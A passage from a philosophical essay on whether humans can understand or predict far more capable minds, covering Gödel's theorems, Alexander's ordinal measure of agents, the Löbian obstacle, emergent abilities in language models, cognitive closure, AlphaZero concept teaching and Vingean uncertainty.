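3. If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G.
4. By step 1, a consistent T doesn't prove G, so it can't prove Con(T) either.

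We can add Con(T) to T as a new axiom and get a stronger theory, T₁. If T₁ is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so we can add Con(T₁) to get T₂, and so on.

This case differs from the emergentists' because the next step can be stated in the language of the lower level. Anyone who has learned T can write down Con(T), the statement that T is consistent, but they can't prove it from T alone. They also can't use T to choose the right next step, because if T is consistent, so is the theory we get by adding the false axiom that T is inconsistent. Nobody can refute that theory by reasoning within T.

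Mathematicians who use Peano arithmetic have a reason to prefer Con(T). They believe its axioms are true of the whole numbers, and true axioms can't lead to a contradiction. This is a good reason, but it rests on their understanding of what the axioms mean, not on a derivation from them.

Stronger theories can also prove new things about familiar numbers. For example, take 3 and write it in base 2 as 2 + 1. Change every 2 to a 3, which gives 3 + 1, and subtract 1 to get 3. Then change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, which gives 3 again. Continuing in the same way, the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If we start from 4, which is 2², the first change gives 3³ − 1 = 26, and the next numbers are 41, 60 and 83. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that such a sequence always comes back down to 0, whatever number we start from, although the one that starts from 4 takes a number of steps with more than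 121 million digits. (When we write the starting number in base 2, we also have to write any exponents in base 2.)

Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence reaches 0 from any particular starting number. But Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that it can't prove the general claim that this happens for every starting number, although set theory can. A person who knew only Peano arithmetic could understand the general claim and check it for small numbers, and might well guess that it was true.

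### Ranking minds by the ordinals they know

Goodstein's proof uses ordinals, which start with 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all of these, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. The ordinal ω · 2 comes after all of those. Any descending sequence of ordinals is finite, however high it starts. For example, the first step down from ω must lead to a finite number, which leaves only finitely many more steps.

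Samuel Allen Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) uses ordinals to rank minds. Alexander is a living logician, not the Samuel Alexander who wrote about deity. He measures what an agent knows rather than what it achieves, and he compares his agents to a machine alone in an empty room that does nothing but list theorems forever. The agents know all the logical consequences of what they know, and everything they know is true. They are also mechanical, meaning that a computer program could list everything they know.

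To name ordinals, he uses computer programs:

- A program that stops without printing anything stands for 0.
- A program that prints only that program stands for 1, and a program that prints only the program for 1 stands for 2.
- In general, a program that prints only programs of this kind stands for the smallest ordinal above all of theirs.
- A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever therefore stands for ω.

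A reader who noticed the pattern in 0, 1, 2 could jump to ω without writing out every step. Alexander suggests that each further kind of ordinal takes a new creative jump to reach, and conjectures that each jump requires more intelligence than the ones before. No program can make all the jumps by printing every program of this kind and nothing else. Such a program would also be of this kind, so it would have to print itself, and its ordinal would then have to be larger than itself, which is impossible.

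An agent's level is the smallest ordinal above every ordinal for which the agent knows a program. Alexander's main theorem is that if agent A knows B's code, and knows that B is truthful, then A's level is higher than B's. His proof works as follows:

1. Since A knows B's code, A can write a program that prints every program B knows to stand for an ordinal.
2. Since A knows that B is truthful, A knows that everything this program prints really does stand for an ordinal.
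3. A therefore knows that the new program stands for an ordinal too, and this ordinal is above all of those B knows.

Suppose B knows programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, but not for ω. A can print B's whole list. The program that does this stands for ω, so A's level is at least ω + 1.

Therefore, no agent can know both its own code and its own truthfulness, as William Reinhardt proved in 1985. There also can't be an endless chain of agents in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next, because their levels would descend forever. We can accept this result even if we don't think the levels measure intelligence.

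There is good reason to doubt that a higher level means greater intelligence. Telling an agent that a certain program stands for some enormous ordinal would sharply raise its level, but the agent would be no better at discovering ordinals for itself. Chollet's objection to measuring skill applies here to knowledge. Alexander compares his measure to an IQ score and says that any formal measure will have limits.

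### Must a series of better minds pass every mind?

If each agent in an endless series is significantly more intelligent than the one before, must the series eventually surpass any given agent?

If we measure intelligence in ordinary numbers and each agent scores at least one point more than the last, the answer is yes, because repeatedly adding 1 eventually passes any number. Alexander objects that this follows from a property of numbers, not of intelligence. On his scale, successive agents could have levels ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3 and so on without any of them reaching ω · 2. He imagines a master that designs better and better assistants for ever but deliberately keeps them all less intelligent than itself.

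Gödel's theorem gives an example that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. If we start from Peano arithmetic and repeatedly add a statement that the latest theory is consistent, each theory is stronger than the last. But set theory proves that every theory in this series is consistent, so none of them is as strong as set theory. This is worse than the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, which stays below 1 because each gain is smaller than the one before, whereas here each step is of the same kind as the first.

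It doesn't follow that actual machines will improve in this way. Alexander has shown that the answer depends on the scale, and we have no proof that his scale is the right one for machines. But anyone who argues that machines will surpass us because each one is better than the last needs to say more about the improvements than that they will continue.

### Can a mind design a better one?

Alexander also uses his theorem to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. The designer presumably knows its successor's code. If it wants an intelligent successor, it will also make sure that the successor doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods. But an agent that knows another's code and knows that it is truthful has a higher level than the other, so each machine would have a lower level than its designer. No chain of such agents can be endless, so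 the process would have to stop.

One objection is that the successor might learn things from the world that its designer didn't know. Alexander replies that at any moment the successor has made only finitely many observations, and we could tell the designer what they were. He accepts that two designers could get around the argument by each writing half of a machine and keeping their half secret from the other, so that neither knew the whole code. His later paper *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) develops this idea and argues that idealized machines need to collaborate to reproduce. The Knight-Darwin Law is the biological principle that no endless line of organisms can consist entirely of offspring with a single parent.

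A designer working alone can also avoid the argument's conclusion, by building a machine without knowing that it is truthful. Suppose a designer's mathematical knowledge consists of what it can prove in T. It can easily write a program that lists everything that follows from T together with Con(T). If T is true, the new machine is truthful and can prove more than its designer, even though the designer can't prove that it is truthful. The theorem limits which machines a designer can certify as truthful, but Alexander treats it as a limit on which machines a designer can build. Companies already release language models knowing that some of what the models say is false.

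The levels also leave out speed. A designer could build a machine that knew slightly fewer ordinals but reasoned a million times faster, and most people would call that machine more intelligent. A chain that must end can also be very long. After a machine at level ω, the next in the chain could be at level one trillion, and a trillion more could follow at lower levels. The explosion might have done everything people hoped or feared before the chain ended.

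### Trusting a successor

A mind that can build a successor it can't certify may still choose not to. *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, 2014) considers agents that act only when they can prove that the action serves their goal. Suppose such an agent is considering building a more capable successor that will follow the same rule. The agent can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor will think of things the agent hasn't, so it needs a general proof that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action really is safe.

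If both of them use the theory T, the agent has to prove in T that T's proofs about safety can be trusted. But by a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when T already proves P. The agent could therefore approve only actions that it could prove safe itself.

An agent could approve a successor that used a weaker theory. Suppose T₀ is Peano arithmetic, T₁ adds the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, which can trust one that uses T₈. After ten generations, the successor uses T₀ and can't approve another agent like itself. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

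Letting agents trust successors that use the same theory can go wrong too. Suppose an agent must ensure that somebody eventually presses a button. It reasons that its successor will act only after proving that somebody will press the button, and that whatever the successor proves is true, so it can safely leave the job to the successor. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and so on. Every agent has a proof that somebody will press the button, but nobody ever does. If there is a deadline, we can avoid both problems by starting from a theory strong enough for the number of generations involved, but that doesn't help a line of agents meant to continue forever.

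The two authors found only partial solutions. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), they granted that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. People don't either. A teacher can have good grounds for trusting a student who has surpassed her, such as years of careful work and results that others have confirmed, without proving that the student will never make a mistake. The obstacle therefore doesn't show that trust in a stronger mind is unreasonable. But we can't guarantee such a mind's behaviour from our lower level, because a guarantee has to come from a level above that mind.

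The theories also differ in strength, not speed. An agent that uses T₁ can prove that it is safe to trust a successor that uses T₀, even if the successor finds proofs far faster than the agent does. The agent can deduce that all of the successor's conclusions will be true without working out what any of them will be.

### Predicting larger language models from smaller ones

Researchers can test such deductions on language models. Developers often train a family of models that differ mainly in size, so researchers can make predictions from the smaller ones and check them against the larger ones.

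One general property of a model, its loss, is easy to predict. The loss is the model's average error in guessing the next piece of a text, which is what it learns to do during training. It falls smoothly as developers increase the size of the model and the amount of training text. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had accurately predicted the model's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

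It is harder to predict what a model with a lower loss will be able to do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached about 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then improved sharply.

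Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers mark the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

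| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the left-hand column, but someone who saw only the right-hand column would think it suddenly learned to add. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right, the sharp jumps in arithmetic largely disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities on a large collection of tests came from two ways of marking, neither of which gives partial credit.

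This explains many of the jumps well, and it should make us suspicious of any ability that seems to appear suddenly. But it doesn't make the abilities easy to predict. An accountant needs the whole sum to be right, so for her the jump is real. To predict it, researchers would have to find the smoother measure beforehand and extrapolate it accurately. If they predicted 90% accuracy per digit and the model achieved 95%, they would expect it to get about a third of the sums right, but it would get well over half.

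Some trends also reverse. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes a test in which models judge whether a past bet was a sensible decision, regardless of whether it won. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse because they were more likely to judge the decision by its result. GPT-4 did very well, though anyone extending the earlier trend would have predicted that it would do poorly.

More recent studies disagree about how often prediction works. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different texts, could change the trend completely. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), however,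 Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple found that a simple formula could predict accuracy on several popular tests directly from the computing power used in training, for models of up to 17 billion parameters. They kept the ratio of training text to model size fixed, which may explain part of the difference, since trends should be steadier when fewer things vary.

Predicting which of two models will be better is easier than predicting how good either will be. In *DataDecide* (2025), Ian Magnusson and colleagues trained small models on 25 collections of text to see which were best. The ranking from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections would be better for models with a billion parameters in about 80% of comparisons. That is useful to a developer choosing a collection, though a billion parameters is small by current standards.

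Whether a model gains an ability can also depend on chance. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same model that differed only in their random starting points. On some tasks, some copies learned the skill and others didn't, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of copies that learned it could rise gradually, but researchers who trained only one copy of each size might see a sudden jump. In such cases, researchers can predict the odds that a larger model will have an ability, but not whether a particular one will.

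All of these studies also start from an existing test. To extend a curve for arithmetic, researchers have to know what arithmetic is and how to mark the answers. They can't draw a curve for an ability that nobody has thought of testing, however many small models they train.

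## Could there be thoughts that no human can have?

Some abilities of a higher mind may go untested because nobody has thought of them yet. Others may depend on concepts that no human can form, so nobody could ever think of those abilities. We might still have good reason to call a mind with such concepts intelligent, even though we could never have some of the thoughts that made it intelligent.

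Most of our ignorance is less serious than that. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, gives the example of a dinosaur named Bob, who lived 90 million years ago where Wolpert's house now stands. Nobody will ever find out how many cells Bob had, but we understand the question and know what an answer would look like.

We can also understand many things only with help. Hardly anyone could invent calculus alone, but millions of teenagers learn it from teachers. The mathematicians who proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map needed a computer to check more than a thousand cases.

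If there are thoughts that no human can have, no teacher or computer could help us have them. Noam Chomsky illustrates this kind of limit with rats. A rat can learn to turn right at every second fork in a maze. But according to Chomsky, it can't learn to turn right only at the forks whose numbers are prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on), however long we train it. The rat keeps taking wrong turns without knowing that it lacks the concept of a prime number.

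### Cognitive closure

The usual term for this condition is cognitive closure, which comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend far enough to grasp it. A monkey may be able to grasp a theory that a rat can't, and we may be able to grasp one that a monkey can't. McGinn adds that a mind's inability to grasp a property doesn't make the property any less real.

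To show that even a fairly capable mind can have such limits, he imagines one that works as Hume thought ours did, with each of its ideas copying something it has experienced. This mind would have ideas of tables and thunder. But nobody perceives the properties of atoms, so it could never form ideas of them or understand a theory that relied on them.

McGinn thinks we are in a similar position with consciousness. He argues that some property of the brain must explain why we are conscious, but that we cannot form a concept of it. When we introspect, we notice thoughts and feelings, but not how they depend on the brain. When we examine a brain, we find cells and electric currents, from which we can infer only other physical things.

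That last step is doubtful. Physicists started by watching objects fall and ended up with the idea of curved space-time, which is nothing like a falling object. McGinn may have shown only that nobody has found the right concept yet.

Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with animals is misleading, because a monkey doesn't understand the questions whose answers are beyond it, whereas we do understand questions about consciousness. This is a real difference, but understanding a question doesn't guarantee that we can understand the answer. For example, a four-year-old can ask why the sky is blue but may not be able to understand the explanation. McGinn's definition is useful even if he is wrong about consciousness.

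### People who never pass a mental age of nine

In chapter 6 of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel argues that some truths may be beyond us, without trying to identify any of them. He starts with people who never pass a mental age of nine, which means that as adults they do about as well on intelligence tests as an average nine-year-old. They can talk and know a great deal about the world, but Nagel says that they can't come to understand general relativity or Gödel's theorem. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

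1. Imagine a world in which everybody is like this. Gödel's theorem is still true there, although nobody can understand it.
2. Someone in that world might wonder whether there are truths that none of them could ever understand. If she decided that there were, she would be right, even though she couldn't give an example.
3. There could be higher beings who understand things that we can't, just as we understand things that she can't. They could correctly say that some truths are beyond us.
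4. If those higher beings didn't exist, the same truths would still be beyond us, although nobody would be able to say so.

The argument shows that it makes sense to suppose that some truths are beyond us, and that our failure to give an example is no evidence against the idea. It doesn't show that such truths exist, though Nagel thinks it likely that they do.

We can talk about what we can't conceive of, because we can refer to something without grasping what it is like. A woman who has been blind from birth can know that blood and ripe tomatoes have the same colour, although she doesn't know what red looks like. Similarly, we can use general words such as "something" and "true" to say that there may be truths we can't understand.

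### Davidson's objection

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we can make no sense of a set of concepts we could never translate into our own. He assumed that a creature with concepts has a language, so he asked whether a language could be largely true but untranslatable.

Davidson's answer depends on how we explain truth. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. To say what makes the German sentence true, we have to use a sentence in our own language. If a sentence can't be translated, we can't do this, and Davidson held that we then don't understand what it would mean to call the sentence true. He also thought that if we failed to translate any of a creature's noises, we would have as much reason to doubt that they were a language as to believe that they expressed concepts foreign to us.

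Davidson considers whether an interpreter could help. Suppose we can translate the language of Saturn, and the Saturnians tell us they can translate the language of Pluto, which we can't. He replies that we would then have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnians correctly.

Nagel answers by applying Davidson's argument to the people with a mental age of nine. A philosopher among them could argue, as Davidson does, that it makes no sense to speak of truths that can't be expressed in their language. She would be wrong, because Gödel's theorem is such a truth. If the argument would lead her to a false conclusion, we can't rely on it either.

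Nagel's reply is good, but it doesn't answer all of Davidson's argument. Nagel's imagined people share most of our concepts, so we could translate nearly everything they say. If we couldn't translate anything a creature did or said, it is hard to see what reason we would have to credit it with thoughts. Davidson's argument is much weaker against a mind we mostly understand, because we could have good evidence that the parts we can't translate mean something. For example, people who could never follow the equations of electromagnetism could still see that engineers who use them build radios that work.

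### Wolpert's case that our minds are limited

Wolpert, who revised his essay in 2024, goes further than Nagel and argues that our science and mathematics probably cannot capture all of physical reality.

Wolpert starts from evolution. High abstract intelligence is very rare among the species that have ever lived, and a brain uses more energy for its weight than almost any other organ. He infers that in evolutionary terms "it is stupid to be smart", and that natural selection would have given our ancestors little more intelligence than they needed to survive on the savanna. If understanding reality fully takes an ability that didn't help them survive and wasn't a side effect of one that did, we don't have it.

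The same reasoning seems to predict that we can't do quantum physics, which was no use to hunter-gatherers either. Wolpert acknowledges this problem and suggests that language, culture and technology have built on one another and greatly magnified our original abilities. But they may not have given us any new kinds of ability, so the apparent chasm between us and other animals may be only a "small divot" compared with what lies beyond us.

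The evolutionary argument gives us no reason to expect that we can understand everything. But natural selection didn't select us for reading or playing the piano, and we can do both. The argument can't settle the point in dispute, which is whether reality contains anything we could understand only with an ability we lack.

Wolpert also offers two statistical arguments. One is that every other species lacks the abilities needed to understand reality fully, because there are parts of our science that none of its members could understand. We don't know whether we lack them too, so he treats the other species as data and humans as the next case. Laplace's rule of succession is that if n cases have all turned out the same way, the chance that the next one will too is

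(n + 1)/(n + 2)

With a billion species, this makes it almost certain that we have limits as well.

Wolpert admits that this argument is crude, but its more serious flaw is that it misapplies Laplace's rule. The rule works only if we have no reason to think that the next case is different from the others, and we already know that humans are very different from other species in scientific ability. The same reasoning would make it almost certain that humans can't do long division, because no other species can.

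His other statistical argument is more plausible. Living things as a whole have gained new kinds of mental ability over evolutionary time, and Wolpert thinks they have never lost any outside the mass extinctions. If this trend continues, some future organisms will have kinds of ability that no species has today. But we can't be sure it will.

### Questions we could not ask

Wolpert also finds it suspicious that people write all of mathematics as finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, the same form as human language. He thinks it would be very lucky if a tool people developed for talking round the campfire could also describe all of reality. He compares us to ants that could describe the world only in terms of scent trails and thought themselves fortunate that this was enough. Mathematicians do study infinitely long sentences, but Wolpert points out that they have to use finite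 ones to define them.

The comparison with ants isn't quite fair, because ants can't describe our language in scent, whereas we can describe scent trails, magnetic fields, whale songs and much else that is nothing like a sentence. This suggests that finite strings of symbols are unusually flexible, though it doesn't prove that they can describe everything.

Wolpert's best-known example is the paramecium, a single-celled creature that can sense chemicals in the water. It can't understand our questions about reality or our answers to them, and it has no concept of a question. He asks whether there are other concepts, as basic as that of a question, that we would need in order to understand reality but can't imagine.

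This limit is more extreme than the one McGinn describes, since McGinn thinks we can at least ask how the brain produces consciousness. It also differs from limits such as Gödel's theorem and the halting problem. Wolpert uses these earlier in his essay to argue that there could be more powerful minds than ours, but he says they aren't the kind of limit that interests him most. We can describe exactly what these limits prevent us from doing, so we can conceive of being able to do it.

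He ends with six ways in which we might learn more:

- We might build a computer that can solve problems no ordinary computer can.
- We might extend our own minds, for example with devices connected to our brains.
- We might learn to communicate with whales, or with the trees of a forest if they turn out to communicate with one another.
- We might make contact with intelligent life elsewhere in the universe.
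- We might have descendants, whether they evolve naturally or we design them, who can conceive of more than we can.
- We might create artificial intelligences that can.

The first proposal doesn't fit Wolpert's own distinction very well, because a computer that solved the halting problem would answer questions we can already ask. He also argues that no human could work out in general what AI systems will do once they make automatic contracts with one another, because the problem is uncomputable. But we can describe this limit too, and it also applies to ordinary computers.

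The remaining proposals mostly involve asking a different or better mind. Wolpert expects our successors to arrive within 50 to 100 years, and suggests asking them. If they told us that some ideas were beyond us, we couldn't ask for an example, because any idea we could understand wouldn't be beyond us. We would have to judge their answer by how often they had been right about things we could check. If they said there were no such ideas, they might just share our blind spots.

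### Can we understand anything that can be explained?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans can in principle understand anything that can be explained, because any mind able to create and criticise new explanations can do so. He compares minds with general-purpose computers, which can all run the same programs given enough time and memory. A higher mind might think faster or remember more, but we could compensate with time, notebooks and computers. He considers the claim that only superhumans could understand some explanations no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

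*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar view about AI systems, which it calls Strong Explanatory Optimism. On this view, we could understand such systems with enough time, concise explanations and memory aids. The opposite view is that some AI systems could have "alien concepts", which affect what the system does but could never be understood by any human.

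The comparison with computers isn't enough to establish Deutsch's conclusion. Given enough time and paper, we could carry out every step of a more intelligent machine's program by hand, but that doesn't mean we would understand its thoughts. John Searle made a related point in 1980 when he imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding Chinese. Deutsch therefore also has to show that every mind able to create explanations can understand the explanations of every other such mind, and nobody has proved this.

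He could point out that capable people have so far been able to learn every scientific theory if they were willing to make the effort. But humans discovered all those theories, so at least one human could understand each of them. Our past success is little evidence that we could understand ideas no human could have discovered.

Nagel's example also counts against the charge of supernaturalism. General relativity isn't supernatural, even though some people can't understand it. Deutsch could reply that those people need only more speed and memory to understand it. If he is right, the example doesn't undermine his view, but we don't know whether he is.

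Even if we could understand everything in principle, there is much that we won't understand in practice. Yampolskiy (2019) doesn't discuss Deutsch, but in effect replies to him in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that people will fail to understand some of a superintelligent machine's explanations, even if they could understand them given infinite time. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. At one step per second, a person would need about 32,000 years to complete a calculation with a trillion steps.

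Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that uses a hundred facts about each applicant to decide who gets a mortgage. If it lists all hundred, with the weight it gave to each, the applicant will learn very little. If it lists only the two most important, she will understand the explanation, but it won't be accurate, because the other 98 also affected the decision. He concludes that for some decisions no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible.

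But complete accuracy is too much to ask of an explanation. An engineer can explain why a bridge collapsed by pointing to a cracked bolt, without listing the position of every molecule in the steel. The mortgage example also needn't contain any idea that the applicant couldn't grasp, since each of the hundred facts might be as ordinary as her salary. Yampolskiy has shown that some explanations may be too long for us, but it doesn't follow that they contain concepts we can't form.

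Yampolskiy claims that some concepts would take an IQ above 250 to understand, and that no human has ever scored that high. This doesn't help much in answering whether there could be thoughts no human can have, since IQ scores only compare people with one another.

Chess provides a clear case of an explanation that is too long for a human to understand. Computers have found positions with only seven pieces in which one side can force checkmate but needs more than 500 moves to do it. We can check that any one of those moves is legal, and a computer can check that the whole sequence works, but even the best players can't see the purpose of most of the moves.

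Deutsch and Yampolskiy could therefore both be right. A hospital that has to decide this week whether to follow a machine's advice can't use the fact that its doctors could understand the machine's reasoning in 32,000 years. But a philosopher asking whether there are concepts humans can't form should care a great deal whether a thought would take humans a very long time or is impossible for them to have.

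### Teaching grandmasters what a machine had learned

Researchers have tested whether people can learn ideas that a machine developed on its own. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players didn't have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. A version of the work appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025.

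AlphaZero's neural network turns a position into a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to another list, v. Multiplying each number in v by the matching number in z and adding up the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present.

To find v, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a v that satisfied

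v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a rejected one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Many lists can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to make most of the entries zero.

They then removed concepts that were useless or already familiar. To test whether a concept was useful, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it. They kept the concept only if the weaker version then did better on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts.

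Three of the four grandmasters had ratings between 2,700 and 2,800, and the other was rated between 2,600 and 2,700. Each of them first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a definition of any concept. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. They report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

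| Grandmaster | Before studying the solutions | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Altogether, the grandmasters solved 13 of the first 52 puzzles and 24 of the second 52.

In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's position, then retreated it to the same square. In one line of play, this weakness later let White give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still come out ahead. The grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in all four of the first puzzles for this concept but found it in two of the four new ones.

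Another concept was harder to learn. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected its move in a later one because the opponent could try to stay ahead in material. AlphaZero's evaluation gave more weight to gaining space and to how badly placed the opponent's rook would be.

The results are good evidence that people can learn at least some of what a superhuman machine has discovered for itself. But the study is small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final stage. Matching AlphaZero's move doesn't prove that a player has the same concept, although the grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood many of its plans.

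The study provides much less evidence about whether some concepts are beyond human understanding. The grandmasters could discuss AlphaZero's plans in terms they already knew, such as space and weak pawns. The plans were new to them mostly in how they combined and prioritized these ideas. Schut and colleagues also discarded every concept they couldn't teach to a weaker program from examples, and their method can't find concepts that AlphaZero stores in a more complicated form than a single list of numbers. If AlphaZero had a concept that no human could learn, they might easily have missed it.

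### Searching for concepts that humans lack

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, want researchers to search language models for such concepts. They divide everything a model represents and uses, which they call M, into two parts. H contains whatever we can adequately match with human concepts, and X contains the rest. They call the members of X xeno-representations, from the Greek word for "foreign".

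We can imagine a mermaid because we know what women and fish are, so a strange combination of familiar ideas isn't a thought that no human can have. Pierucci and colleagues ask us instead to consider what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A model may represent both as points in the same space, with another point midway between them. That point has no significance by itself, but if the model used it consistently, it might correspond to a distinction for which we have no concept.

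They also give a mathematical argument that there are more possible distinctions than descriptions:

1. We can list all finite descriptions in order, starting with the shortest, so there are only as many of them as there are whole numbers.
2. If a model has infinitely many possible internal states, each set of those states is a possible distinction, between the states in the set and the states outside it.
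3. Cantor proved that an infinite collection has more subsets than there are whole numbers.
4. Therefore, some of the distinctions have no finite description.

This doesn't show that any model uses a distinction we can't describe. There are more sets of possible positions for a football than there are finite descriptions, but footballs aren't beyond our understanding. Nearly all of these sets are arbitrary and useless to us. Real computers have only finitely many states, so we could in principle describe any distinction between those states with a list, although the list might be impossibly long. Pierucci and colleagues accept both points, and say that only experiments can show whether models have xeno-representations.

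They propose looking for a structure inside a model that meets three conditions. Researchers must be able to find it repeatedly in different contexts. Changing it must affect what the model does in a consistent way that differs from the effect of a random change. Attempts to say what it means must keep failing or producing conflicting answers, even though the structure stays the same.

Pierucci and colleagues' examples are hypothetical, since they haven't carried out this search and don't claim to have found a xeno-representation. In one, the same structure in a model responds to a deceptive promise, an unexpected turn in a piece of music, and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. We might call all three "a broken expectation", but the model might be using a more exact distinction that we have no word for.

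They do report related experiments by other researchers, in which programs trained to cooperate invented codes that worked almost perfectly but that people found hard to interpret. Machines can therefore communicate in ways we don't readily follow, but this doesn't show that they were expressing ideas we couldn't have, any more than an undeciphered script shows that its writers thought differently from us.

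Pierucci and colleagues think that researchers have mostly found familiar concepts in language models because they have mostly looked for familiar ones. For example, a researcher studying how a model represents refusal begins by collecting cases in which it refuses. This explanation is reasonable. Schut and colleagues searched differently, starting from AlphaZero's own choices instead of a list of human concepts. The concepts they found were still partly familiar, but they searched only one chess program and kept only the concepts they could teach.

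Pierucci and colleagues define a xeno-representation as one for which no adequate human concept exists, but humans may be able to form such a concept later. Nobody had the concept of oxygen in 1700, but chemists acquired it within a century. Pierucci and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they hope researchers will eventually understand some of the structures they find.

If researchers find a structure that nobody can interpret, they could try to teach it as Schut and colleagues did, by showing people examples and testing them on new ones. If people learned to classify the new examples correctly, that would be good evidence that humans can form the concept. If they failed, someone else might still succeed with better examples or more time. Schut and colleagues say that the chess concept one of their grandmasters failed to learn may need more examples.

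## What can be concluded about a mind far more capable than ours?

A much more capable mind might have concepts that no human can form, but we could still draw some conclusions about it. For example, we might conclude that it would beat us at a game, or that we could check a proof it gave us. These conclusions need different premises, and some of them fail if the mind surpasses us only at certain things.

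### Expecting to lose without knowing how

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, reported that writers who tried to work out the consequences felt "an opaque wall across the future". A novelist can tell us that a general is brilliant, but the general can only explain plans that the novelist could think of.

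Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, debated with Vinge whether we could understand minds far more capable than ours. People reason about their superiors in general terms whenever they play a game against someone much better than they are. An insect can't do this, so our position differs from the insect's in an analogy that Hal Finney described and many people find attractive. In that analogy, a higher mind is to us as we are to insects, and we have no more hope of understanding it than an insect has of understanding human society.

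Suppose a club player faces the world champion, whose Elo rating is 800 points higher. She expects to lose, but she can't predict how. Even if she had a 50% chance of guessing each of the champion's moves, her chance of guessing 40 in a row would be about one in a trillion.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a page from an online reference site, gives a simple reason why she can't predict them all:

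1. Suppose she could predict the champion's move in every position.
2. Then she could make that move herself whenever she reached such a position.
3. So she would play as well as the champion.
4. She doesn't play that well, so she can't predict every move.

"Vingean uncertainty" is Yudkowsky's name for the state of mind of someone trying to predict a more capable mind. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, as we become surer of a program's ability, we become less sure of its exact actions and surer of their final outcome.

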